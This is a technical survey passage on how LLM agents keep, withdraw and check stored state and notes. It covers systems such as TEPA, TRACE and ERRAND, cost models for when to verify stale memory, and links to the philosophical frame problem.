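An entry's date and source can't show that it was false when written. If the agent misread a tool's reply at step 5, its note will still have the right date and name the right tool. A date also can't show that the recorded fact later changed silently, as in StaleWorld.

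### Withdrawing contradicted entries

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, propose withdrawing an entry when later evidence contradicts it. Each entry has a key, such as "B's lock", and a value, such as "locked". The system counts s observations that support the value and f that conflict with it, and estimates the chance that the entry is still valid:

`q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)`

The system withdraws an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to drop an entry with a long record of success. After 20 supporting observations, it would take 49 conflicting ones to bring q below 0.3, at 21/71. A second rule therefore uses only recent outcomes and can withdraw the entry much sooner. Withdrawn entries go into an archive that ordinary searches skip, and the system can restore them if they become true again.

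In the main test, an agent learns which tool works for each kind of task, and then the correct tool changes without notice. After the change, an agent that kept every entry active succeeded 21% of the time, an agent with no memory 31%, and TEPA 95%. Most of TEPA's errors came in the first few attempts. The results were nearly the same with real data files. An ordinary program chose the actions in these tests, so they show that the storage rule works but not how a language model would use it.

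TEPA has no such advantage when new facts arrive as plain statements. On a public benchmark of that kind, it scored 89%, the same as replacing each old value with the newest one. It scored 4% on questions that require combining several facts.

TEPA depends on recognising that two pieces of evidence concern the same key. A broken leg and a cycling habit have different keys, so TEPA would not connect them. TEPA also needs contradicting evidence, which may arrive only after the agent has acted on the bad entry. A few failed attempts are acceptable when the agent is choosing a tool for a data file, but not when it is deleting a folder, where even one mistake is too many.

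### Checking records when an agent returns

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaves a team and returns after others have changed things. For example, the agent saves an itinerary, and while it is away the team replaces the hotel and the railway reschedules the train. TRACE combines the agent's saved state with a log of what changed after it left.

TRACE first removes entries that the log explicitly replaces. A language model then looks for events that might indirectly undermine an entry, and a second check decides whether they do. TRACE keeps a remaining entry only if the agent may see it and the entry is still in force, applies to the agent's task and has a recorded source. If the entries it keeps do not cover the agent's unfinished duties, TRACE can block the return.

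In one test, the old state was still valid in half the cases and stale in the rest. Restoring everything worked only when the state was still valid. Starting with an empty memory avoided all the stale information but also lost everything valid. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the stale information, depending on the model.

On the *STALE* scenarios with related facts, TRACE scored 18.5 to 27.5 points higher than the best alternative in the main comparison. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem scored 81% and TRACE scored 59%. TRACE gave no consistent benefit when updates explicitly replaced the old facts. Its accuracy also fell as absences grew longer, from 73% to 43% on one set of episodes.

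TRACE can only use changes recorded in the log, so it misses silent ones. Xiong and colleagues also state that their source check does not certify that the source was right, so an entry that was false from the start can also pass.

### Testing entries before saving them

False entries are easiest to stop before they enter the record. One version of TEPA tests a new entry on up to three tasks before activating it. One task checks whether the entry helps where it should, and the others check whether it does harm in a contrasting case or an unrelated area. At least 60% of the trials must succeed, including one where the entry should help.

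Zhou and colleagues tested this with users whose preferences changed. Replacing old preferences with new ones succeeded 69% of the time, and adding the trials raised this to 86%. Combining the trials with withdrawal reached 91%, no better than having no memory. In this test, the safeguards prevented harm from bad entries but did not make the memory useful.

Checks like those in PoS, which compare a draft record with what the agent has observed, are useful when no one can run trials. Such a check may achieve little if the same model does the checking and has no better information, as the Pokémon reviewer shows. A directory listing after the move would have kept "C is in the archive" out of the file agent's notes. But the line about B's lock would have passed the same kind of test at step 2, because B was locked then.

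## What keeping and checking state costs

The file agent could avoid most stale records by rereading every lock before every action. With 100 files, that would mean 100 reads before each action, nearly all of them confirming what the agent had already recorded.

Keeping external state and checking it both cost money and delay the user. The model generates tokens to write a record, then processes them again at each later step. A re-query takes a tool call, and its result makes the history longer. A check can also use up an action that the agent needed for its task, as when a robot walks back to see whether a door is still open.

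### When a record is cheaper than the history

Keeping a record alongside the full history makes every step more expensive. PoS, for example, used about five times as many tokens as the raw history in one test. Replacing the history with a record saves money once the task is long enough.

Suppose each step adds h tokens to the history. Over T steps, an agent that keeps everything reads about hT/2 tokens per step on average. An agent with a record reads R tokens per step (the record and the latest observation) and writes an update of w tokens, each of which costs as much as k input tokens. The record is cheaper when

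`hT/2 > R + kw`

With h = 50, R = 250, w = 40 and k = 4, the right-hand side is 410, so the record costs less than the history in tasks longer than about 16 steps. But many providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. This favours the history, which grows only at the end, over a record that changes at each step. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the break-even point rises to about 145 steps.

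Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, remove the cost of writing by having ordinary code keep the record. After each step, a program φ computes

`new state = φ(old state, last action, new observation)`

and the model then sees the new state instead of the history. A language model proposed these programs, and a genetic algorithm combined and varied the better ones. A program was acceptable only if it used fewer tokens than a simple starting program and the agent kept at least 90% of its success rate with the full history. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the average number of tokens it read per step in some of the tasks.

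| Task | Full history | Learned state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, put an object somewhere | 281 | 82 | −71% |
| ALFWorld, heat an object first | 555 | 172 | −69% |
| ALFWorld, find and place two objects | 430 | 402 | −7% |
| ScienceWorld, classification | 395 | 169 | −57% |
| ScienceWorld, forces | 394 | 412 | +5% |
| BabyAI, find an object in nine rooms | 3,967 | 218 | −95% |

Across ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the learned states and 80.2% with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. With only recent history, about as long as the learned state, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. In the two-object and forces tasks, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps, which explains the small or negative savings.

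The largest saving was in BabyAI, where an episode can last 576 steps. The history grew by 48.5 tokens per step, while the learned state stayed at about 250 tokens. These token counts ignore discounts for repeated text. With the discount assumed above, the 95% saving would shrink to about half.

Finding the programs also took a lot of computation. For the first task in the table, the search used 2.0 million tokens to write and criticise programs, and ran 768 trial episodes. The learned state saves 199 tokens per step, or about 2,000 in a ten-step episode, so the agent would need about 1,000 episodes to save as many tokens as were used to write and criticise the programs, even without counting the trials. The method therefore suits an agent that does the same kind of job many times.

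The harm from leaving out a field the agent needs can far outweigh the savings. When Chittepu and colleagues hid the entries that recorded which objects were clean, success on cleaning tasks fell from 73% to 4%. The agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

### Trusting, checking or solving again

An agent that finds a note from an earlier session can trust it, check it first, or ignore it and solve the task again. Ren and Zhang compare the costs. Let p be the probability that the fact has changed and L the loss from acting on an outdated note. Reusing the note costs C_r, checking it costs C_v, and solving the task again costs C_s. If the check catches every change that matters, the expected costs are:

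`trust: C_r + pL`

`check: C_v + (1 − p)C_r + pC_s`

`solve again: C_s`

Checking therefore beats trusting when

`C_v < p(L + C_r − C_s)`

and beats solving again when

`C_v < (1 − p)(C_s − C_r)`

Suppose reusing a note costs 1, checking it costs 2, solving the problem again costs 20, and relying on a wrong note adds a loss of 100. The first condition becomes 2 < 81p, so checking is better than reusing the note unchecked when p, the probability that the note is wrong, exceeds about 2.5%. The second becomes 2 < 19(1 − p), so checking is better than solving again only when p is below about 89.5%. Above that, the note is too likely to be wrong for checking to be worthwhile.

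| Chance of a change | Trust | Check | Solve again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 50% | 51.0 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 95% | 96.0 | 21.1 | 20 |

If the loss were only 15, checking would never be better than trusting, even if the check took no work, because after finding an error the agent would do 19 units of extra work to avoid a loss of 15.

A weaker check needs a higher p to be worthwhile. If it catches only half the changes, the threshold doubles to about 4.9%. If it catches none, it is not worth running at any p. StaleWorld's three-song check caught none when the change was a sudden jump from further down the list.

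### One note and two shipments

The loss L depends on what the agent is about to do, so the same note may need a check before one action and not before another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before it sends something valuable. A score based only on the note's age or source would be the same in both cases, so the agent can't use it alone to decide when to check.

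A check also has no value unless it can change the decision. Suppose an address has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cost 100, so the expected loss is 10. If the agent intends to ship regardless of the result, checking the address leaves that loss unchanged and adds the cost of the check.

When checks are unreliable, the agent may do best to decline the action altogether. For illustration, suppose the same address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs 2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining costs 20. The formulas that Wang and colleagues derive then give three ranges:

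| Cost of shipping to a wrong address | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 62 | Ship without checking |
| About 62 to 1,440 | Check first |
| Above 1,440 | Decline without checking |

Even after a confirming answer, the address has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. When the loss from an error is above 1,440, that remaining risk is large enough that the check is no longer worth making.

Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. The gate used an average of 1.22 units on checks, compared with 1.84 for a fixed policy with the same information and 1.98 for checking everything. Neither the gate nor the fixed policy let a harmful action through. Checking everything let one through in 24% of cases, probably because the tests included noisy checks and facts that no check covered. The gate was also more cautious, letting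 44% of actions proceed, compared with 63% when everything was checked. The agent completed about 74% of its tasks with the gate and 75% when it checked everything.

### What StaleWorld's agents spent

Ren and Zhang measured costs on StaleWorld, the benchmark of silent database changes, counting one unit for each tool call, five for each model call and one for every thousand tokens. The table gives the cost of each successful attempt over the last three attempts, for the same agents as before.

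| Agent | Database unchanged | Database changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 82.8 units, $0.0138, 23 seconds | 379.1 units, $0.0634, 109 seconds |
| Checked notes | 86.8 units, $0.0122, 19 seconds | 162.9 units, $0.0233, 33 seconds |
| No memory | 206.7 units, $0.0328, 44 seconds | 219.3 units, $0.0349, 47 seconds |

When nothing had changed, the checks added about 5% to the units used, but the agent with checked notes cost less in dollars and ran faster. Whenever a check on a question passed, a few cheap database queries replaced the expensive model calls.

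After the database changed, ordinary notes had a high cost per success only because they so rarely led to one. Multiplying the cost per success by the success rate gives the cost per attempt, which for ordinary notes was about 70 units whether or not the database had changed. The agent did the same amount of work but rarely got the right answer, so someone who watched only the monthly bill would not notice a problem. With checked notes, the cost per attempt rose from 70 to 115 units after the change because the agent had to solve many tasks again.

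These figures exclude the loss L, such as the money that the agent with ordinary notes sent to strangers, and the labour of writing the checks by hand. In a test on 87 tasks, the model wrote the checks itself. After the change, each success took 255 units, compared with 332 for an agent with no memory. On the first attempt after the change, the model's checks rejected 34 of 37 outdated notes.

Letting notes expire with age removes the need to write checks but uses more resources. In the test with changes at irregular times, each success took 113 units when notes expired after two attempts and 91 when they expired after four. An extended version of checked notes took 59. The agent with the shortest expiry wasted most of its effort while nothing relevant was changing. During those periods it made 7.1 model calls per attempt, compared with 0.9 for the agent with checks.

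Checking can also take as much work as solving. If a note gives the total of a user's payments, the agent must read every payment to check it fully, and could then add them up itself. In Ren and Zhang's simulation of such questions, checking and solving again each took 11.5 units. Checking took 6.0 units for notes that depended on a single fact.

### Checks that compete with the task

So far, the agent has been able to check a note whenever the check was worthwhile. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) studies an agent with a limited number of actions, where each check takes the place of a step towards the task.

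In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-8B carries out delivery orders for 2,000 steps in a simulated world. It starts with 26 true notes, such as that a path is open or that an item needs a short fuse, but the world later changes without notice. Checking a note takes one action plus the travel to the right place. When the agent never made a special trip to check, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true and 6.3% of those that relied on an outdated one.

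ERRAND, the system that schedules the checks, first estimates how doubtful each note is. It assumes that a fact switches between two values. At each step, a true note becomes false at rate λ, and a false one becomes true again at rate μ. After Δ steps without a new reading, the probability that the note is false is

`q = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)Δ))`

Apply this to the lock on file B, which the agent last read at step 2. One group of facts in the simulation has λ = 0.004 and μ = 0.006. If colleagues unlock and relock B at those rates, the agent's doubt grows as follows:

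| Steps since the reading | Chance that B is now unlocked |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 28 | 9.8% |
| 50 | 15.7% |
| 100 | 25.3% |
| 200 | 34.6% |
| 500 | 39.7% |

At step 30, the note has about a 10% chance of being wrong. With the illustrative costs above, checking would have been worthwhile from about seven steps after the reading. The chance of error levels off at 40% because somebody may have locked B again. If nobody ever did, it would reach 86% after 500 steps and keep rising towards 100%. When Wu and colleagues removed the possibility of such reversals from ERRAND's estimates, success fell by 5 points.

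ERRAND then estimates what a check would be worth. If g is the benefit of using a true note and ℓ is the harm from using a false one, then

`value of a check = min(qℓ, (1 − q)g)`

In this formula, the earlier costs give g = 19, because using a true note costs 1 instead of 20, and ℓ = 81, because using a false one costs 101 instead of 20. As q increases, the value of a check rises to a peak of 15.4 at q = 19%, then falls. At the peak, trusting the note and solving again have the same expected cost, so the agent gains most from checking. The agent should use the note without checking if it is almost certainly true, and set it aside if it is almost certainly false. The value of a check exceeds its cost of 2 when q is between 2.5% and 89.5%, the same limits as before.

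A check that will inform many later steps is worth more, so ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the note and by how long the answer should stay useful. It also applies a discount for distance, divides by the number of actions the check would take, and runs the check only if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises while the agent is using its whole budget for checks and falls towards a minimum when budget is left over.

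Suppose the agent will use the note about B once, and reading the lock takes two actions. At step 30, the check is worth 7.9, or about 4 per action. With a threshold of 3 per action, the agent reads the lock. With a threshold of 5, it waits until 37 steps after its last reading, when the check is worth 10. With a threshold above 7.7, it never reads the lock.

Whenever the agent passes a place during its ordinary work, ERRAND compares what the agent sees with the notes. Notes about places the agent often passes therefore stay current without separate checks, and the budget goes to the rest. In one recorded case, the fuse that an item needed changed at step 641. An agent that checked eagerly had confirmed the old fuse at step 503 and failed its delivery at step 720. ERRAND's agent saw the new fuse at step 690 while checking something else nearby, and its delivery at step 722 succeeded.

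### Results with and without a cap

The main comparison was with eager checking, which checks the most doubtful note whenever the budget allows. The table shows the success rate on all steps where checking could matter, and the share of steps each agent used for checks. Without checks, the success rate was 51.1%.

| Checks allowed per 100 steps | ERRAND, success | ERRAND, steps spent | Eager, success | Eager, steps spent |
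|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.8% | 6.2% | 57.8% | 6.2% |
| 12 | 71.9% | 10.9% | 61.9% | 12.1% |
| 24 | 71.5% | 10.9% | 66.2% | 24.1% |
| No limit | 71.4% | 11.0% | 67.4% | 70.7% |

Without a cap, ERRAND used 11.0% of steps for checking, while eager checking used 70.7% and still did worse. Uncapped eager checking was slightly ahead on a narrower measure, success on the steps where the agent used a note, at 59.9% compared with 58.6%.

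With 12 checks per 100 steps, choosing which notes to check at random gave 60.8%, about the same as eager checking. A version of ERRAND with badly estimated doubt scored only 58.3%, so the formulas are of little use without good estimates of q. The gains also depended on the model. With a version of Qwen3 half the size, ERRAND beat eager checking by only 2.1 points.

Another agent received the true list of outdated notes, without having to identify them itself, and hid those notes. It succeeded on 70.9% of the steps where it used a note but only 53.8% overall, because hiding a wrong note does not supply the right value.

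### Which notes a model checks by itself

ERRAND uses ordinary code to decide what to check. In most agents, the language model decides, and it may choose badly. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes about a business and let them look up the source records of two. One note banned a certain discount on the grounds that it had driven customers away. A newer record had withdrawn the ban, and a model that looked up the note's source would also see that record.

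Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, checked a note containing an outdated ban only about 20% of the time, and 77% of their decisions followed the ban. When the note contained no ban, they checked it 67% of the time. The models may treat a firm prohibition as settled.

Nakayashiki then used one of the two lookups to fetch the right record, and decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This required knowing which note mattered, but in a further test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit a possible action worked about as well. Models also did better with four lookups instead of two, choosing the critical note 89% of the time.

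### What the calculations assume

All these calculations require an estimate of p, which depends on how each fact changes. In ERRAND's world, the facts and their two possible values are known in advance. If the archive starts locking files on arrival and no note mentions locking, the agent has no recorded fact for which to estimate p. Dates can help estimate p, but Murshed found that repairs based on dates worked worst for the facts that change most. In a second simulated world, as changes became ten times more frequent, the success rate of a fixed schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last fell from 68.3% to 46.7%, while ERRAND's fell only from 69.7% to 67.5%.

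The formulas also treat facts as if they change independently. If a note depends on three facts, each with a 10% chance of having changed, the chance that the note is wrong is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But if the facts are that three files are locked, and a colleague always unlocks them together, the chance is only 10%, and checking one file is enough. Wu and colleagues tested facts that change together and found that the benefit of checking was slightly larger than the formulas predicted, so the assumption did no harm there. It would do more harm if each fact looked fine alone and only the combination was wrong.

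The loss is perhaps the hardest number to estimate. Wang and colleagues sorted errors into a few types, such as a wrong recipient or a policy violation, and fitted weights for them from training examples. A user who asks the file agent to tidy a folder does not say how bad losing C would be. With the illustrative values, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold for checking from 2.5% to 0.2%, so the agent should read B's lock again after a single step.

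## Whether choosing what to record and check is still the frame problem

The cost formulas determine when the file agent should reread B's lock, but only after somebody has decided that B's lock matters. They have no term for a fact that nobody thought to list. Many philosophers use "frame problem" for this wider difficulty of finding the facts that matter without going through all the others. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the problem of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context. If an agent faces this problem whenever it chooses what to record or check, external state may only have moved the problem.

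### Dennett's robots

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their last robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore until the bomb goes off.

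A file agent repeats R1's mistake if it moves the whole drafts folder into the archive and then looks for C at its old path. It behaves like R1D1 if it rereads every fact about every file before each action. R2D1's failure is the most relevant to selection, because an agent has to consider a fact before it can label it irrelevant. Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and picks out the rest without an exhaustive search.

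Dennett imagines that R1D1 has the correct probability of everything that might follow from its action, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon. R1D1 would still have to find that probability among all the others, so better knowledge of the world would not have saved the robots.

Some philosophers think this problem has little to do with the original one. In *Framing the frame problem*, Lormand (1990) argues that Dennett's version is only superficially similar to the frame problem of AI and is easily solved by slight variations on familiar AI methods. The first claim seems right, because the STRIPS copying rule and Reiter's formulas deal with facts that a designer has already chosen to represent and were never meant to choose those facts.

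### Why anything might be relevant

Fodor's *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) gives the main reason to think that choosing what to record and check is hard. Fodor argues that a perceptual system is "encapsulated", meaning that it can draw only on its own limited store of information. This is why two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Thinking, which he compares to scientific discovery, has no such limit, and the higher the mental process, the more it combines information from areas that seem unrelated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, anything could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action.

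The rule that blocks outdated edits is encapsulated in much the same way, since the model's beliefs don't affect it. It is reliable partly because it uses so little information. By contrast, whether the agent may delete the drafts folder could depend on a backup script that reads the folder every night, or on an email from a client who wants an old draft back.

Fast search does not solve the problem of knowing what to search for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. The puzzle is how a reasoner would know to look up those words. Likewise, an agent can search its memory file for "backup" instantly, but it must first realize that backups matter.

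A change that is harmless alone can matter in combination with another, as Ren and Zhang found while building StaleWorld. Their background changes alone left the correct result unchanged in all 678 tasks that used them. But when they added the changes meant to alter the result, a background edit to the contacts interacted with a swapped phone number in 40 tasks and changed the details of the correct target. They found this by recomputing the result in every combined world, which an agent on a budget can't do. Their hand-written checks still worked well, with no wrong-target actions in 822 attempts.

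Fodor also questioned whether most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Logic can express this change concisely, but the assumption that most things stay the same is plausible only if one leaves such facts out, and it is hard to say what principle would justify leaving them out.

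The designer of a state record can face an ordinary version of this. Suppose each file's entry includes the field "editable now", which is true only while a server is running. If the server stops, every file's entry becomes stale. If the record instead stored the server's status in a single entry, only that entry would need correcting. So the copying rule saves work only when someone has chosen fields that change rarely and separately.

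### McDermott's sleeping dogs

Drew McDermott answered that practical programs follow the sleeping dog strategy, as STRIPS did, and do not look for everything that might have changed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but does not check whether there was a spoon in the cup. If there was, its belief about the spoon's location is now wrong.

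McDermott pointed out that people make such mistakes too, often missing consequences they had all the information to foresee, as beginners at chess do. Fodor replied that human limits may be an excuse for restricting what a reasoner considers, but they don't determine where the restriction should be. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that relevance rules lead to a regress. A rule might specify which facts are relevant in a given context, but to apply it, a program must recognise the context, which requires knowing which features of its surroundings are relevant.

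In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Steven Pinker argues that Fodor sets the standard too high by measuring individual reasoning against what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, which is very different from common sense. An agent that tidies folders needs only common sense.

McDermott's strategy also suits an agent with tools better than it suited a program that had only its database. A false belief about the spoon does no harm until somebody wants the spoon, and the robot can then look in the cup. Dennett suspected that people manage in a similar way. They rarely get themselves stuck, perhaps because they supplement careless planning with remembered warnings and frequent checks on their progress. He added that they still have to recall the right warning at the right time.

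### The argument about selection

Against external state, the philosophers' worry becomes an argument in four steps:

1. An agent can't record or check everything.
2. So it has to select.
3. To select well, it must know what may have changed and what matters.
4. Working that out is the problem that external state was meant to remove.

In a small environment, an agent can check everything. Three files have six fluents, and one directory listing may cover them all. Dennett says that the early Shakey's world was simple enough for the robot to consider every frame axiom. But after checking everything, the agent must still decide which differences are a reason to change its plan. If it reacts to every difference, it will discard many notes that are still valid.

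Someone has to choose what to record and check, but a designer may do so long before the task begins. For example, the designer of an edit tool decides once that the tool should compare file versions. This works because a request to edit a file specifies the file, whereas a request to tidy up a folder doesn't specify which facts matter.

Dennett made a similar complaint about programs that relied on "scripts", stored descriptions of typical situations such as a meal in a restaurant. Their designers had tried to solve the agent's frame problems in advance. The programs did well while the world followed the script but usually couldn't recover when it didn't, and someone had to write another provision. StaleWorld's hand-written checks have the same limit. They covered 690 of the 700 main tasks but none of the 87 tasks built from new templates. On those 87, the agent that depended on the checks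 had to solve each task from scratch, and after the database changed it succeeded 55.2% of the time, the same rate as an agent with no memory.

The third step combines two requirements, but an agent can manage without the requirement to know what may have changed. With the checked note for the dinner payment, the agent looks up the phone number every time, whether or not it has reason to suspect a change. Estimating how likely a change is can let the agent skip some lookups, but the lookup works without an estimate.

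The need to know which facts matter is harder to avoid. The agent's earlier work is a good guide to them, because a task's solution probably depends on the facts the agent read while solving it. This is how StaleWorld's checks come to include the phone number.

However, a solution also depends on facts that the agent never considered. Suppose the file agent sees that the drafts folder contains only obsolete files and notes that the folder can be deleted. A check based on what it read would list the files again. Then a colleague sets up a weekly report that uses one of those files as its template. The listing is unchanged, so the check passes, and the deletion breaks the report.

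The conclusion is therefore too strong. The robot in the encyclopedia's example had to revise every belief its action affected before it could safely assume that the rest of the world was unchanged. An agent that rereads facts when it needs them can leave most of its beliefs out of date. It has to work out only what one proposed action depends on, which is a narrower question, and the action itself provides a clue. But the agent can't find the answer in a memory file or a directory listing, so part of the philosophers' problem remains.

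### Checks that the model writes

One reply is that selection only has to be good enough, and that a model can learn to do it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about phones, payments and backup scripts, and nobody had to write a relevance rule for each. The best evidence for this reply comes from a variant of Ren and Zhang's system in which the model decides what each note's check should read.

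The agent first tries to solve the task within 15 model calls. If any calls are left, it can use up to two to write a short program that checks the facts its solution relied on. The model receives the instruction, the code it ran, the results, its own answer or action, and a list of the read-only functions in the applications it used, but not the correct answer.

The harness then tries out the program on a fresh copy of the environment. The program must pass there, make at least two calls, finish within 15 seconds and leave the database as it was. It must also be cheap enough:

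`calls ≤ min(35, max(6, 0.6 × cost of solving the task))`

For example, if solving the task takes about 40 units, the check may use up to 24 calls. If the program fails any of these tests, the agent saves no note. The agent also runs no check on tasks that used all 15 calls, though a reusable note would save the most work on those tasks.

The model produced an acceptable check for 54 of the 87 tasks from new templates. The table shows the success rate of attempts in the second half of the experiment. The agent in the last row always had correct information about which of its notes were outdated.

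| Agent | Database unchanged | Database changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 63.6% | 36.8% |
| No memory | 59.4% | 55.2% |
| Notes with model-written checks | 65.1% | 55.9% |
| Perfect knowledge of outdated notes | 71.3% | 59.0% |

After the change, the agent with model-written checks scored 19.1 points higher than the agent with ordinary notes, mostly because ordinary notes did so much harm. Compared with having no memory, the checks added only 0.7 points, or about two successes in 261 attempts. Their main benefit there was lower cost.

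A better test of selection is how the model's choices compare with a designer's on the same tasks. Ren and Zhang ran both on a sample of 100, half of them questions and half actions. These are the success rates after the change:

| Agent | All tasks | Questions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 28.3% | 0% | 56.7% |
| No memory | 66.3% | 90.7% | 42.0% |
| Hand-written checks | 71.7% | 90.7% | 52.7% |
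| Model-written checks | 69.3% | 85.3% | 53.3% |

The model did nearly as well as the designers overall. It did worse on questions, but not because it reused outdated answers. Neither agent with checks submitted an outdated answer or acted on a wrong target. On these tasks, the model seems to have been quite good at identifying what its solutions depended on.

But the model chose its checks under favourable conditions. It had just solved the task and could see every step. It could write checks only for applications it had used, so they could not detect a change elsewhere, such as in the weekly report that uses the drafts folder. The changes also targeted the records that determined the answer, which a successful solution would usually have read. Ren and Zhang do not report testing the model's checks against the sudden jumps in play counts that defeated their own cheaper check.

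The trial run confirms that a check's program is safe, takes little compute and reads something, but not that it covers the right facts. On the new-template tasks, three of the model's checks passed an outdated note because they omitted a secondary fact that mattered. Another 11 correctly passed after the change because the saved solution was a program that adapted to the new data.

Three misses among 37 outdated notes is about 8%, which may be good enough for choosing a song but probably not for sending money. A check that leaves out a fact also gives the agent no sign of the omission. Dennett thought that a program relying on stereotypes would go on behaving like an insect until it could learn from its errors without a designer's help. An agent could learn which facts it tends to leave out if somebody told it about the failures, but a user may not notice a wrong payment for weeks.

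Even when a check finds the right fact, the model still has to use it. In another variant, a failed check showed the model which fact had changed, along with the old and new values. On the same 100 tasks, this made little difference to the main model, which scored 72.3% after the change instead of 71.7%. A weaker model's score fell from 38.0% to 34.0%. Ren and Zhang suspect that seeing both values led the weaker model to go back to the old one.

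### Oka's benchmark

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, put the philosophers' question directly to language models. The test was zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, and each answered in five separate sessions.

The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are happening. For example, a car has broken down in the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and the mimosa is in bloom. A user wants to go to the library. The model must say which of the ten facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. The prompt then adds construction work and a closed path near the café, and the user also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

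GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 10 on each of six criteria:

- selecting relevant information
- building and updating a picture of the situation
- logical consistency
- adaptability
- quality of the route
- clarity

It saw each model's five answers together, labeled with a number instead of the model's name. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Phi-3, the best of the small open models, averaged 28.0. These models are now old, and current ones would probably score close to the maximum.

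The higher-scoring models sorted the facts sensibly even though nobody had written rules about mimosa or collapsing buildings for them. Dennett's designers would have wanted this ability in their robots. The result also weakens the claim that every context needs its own hand-written list of what is relevant.

But the hardest part is choosing the ten facts, and the prompt already lists them. Fodor's puzzle is how a reasoner picks ten facts out of everything it knows, or thinks of one that nobody has mentioned. The model must also name the facts it can ignore, which is what R2D1 was doing when the bomb went off. This takes a few lines for ten facts, but an agent would never finish if it had to do this for everything it could read on a company's servers.

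The benchmark also does not test persistence. The closed path is in the prompt from the start and any change is announced, so the model never has to revise a belief it has already acted on. The benchmark includes no map, so GPT-4o could judge only whether a route sounded reasonable. Selection is one of six criteria, and a clear, well-organised answer earns points on others.

The scoring is questionable. Oka describes the answers from Phi-3 and a compressed version of it as identical in surface content, yet GPT-4o gave one 28 points and the other 19. Oka acknowledges that only one model judged the answers, that human judges should test the scores, and that the scenario does not fully simulate a real task.

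### Choosing a check without a hint

Nakayashiki's experiment with business notes is closer to what an agent has to do, because the models chose for themselves which notes to check. They mostly did not check the outdated ban. Some were much stronger than Oka's models, so a model that can sort facts on request evidently won't necessarily doubt the right one unprompted.

The instruction to prefer notes that limit an action worked, which partly supports the reply that selection need only be good enough, since a simple rule of thumb was sufficient and the models could follow it. But the rule came from someone who knew that the critical note was a ban. In the dinner payment case, the outdated note records a payment account and forbids nothing, so the same rule could lead the agent to use its few lookups on the wrong notes.

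StaleWorld could support a stricter test, because its designers know which records determine each answer and the harness can log what an agent reads. One could give an agent an old note and a small lookup budget, without asking it to check anything or telling it that anything might have changed, and count how often it reads a relevant record before acting. Some of the changes should be in applications that the earlier solution never opened.
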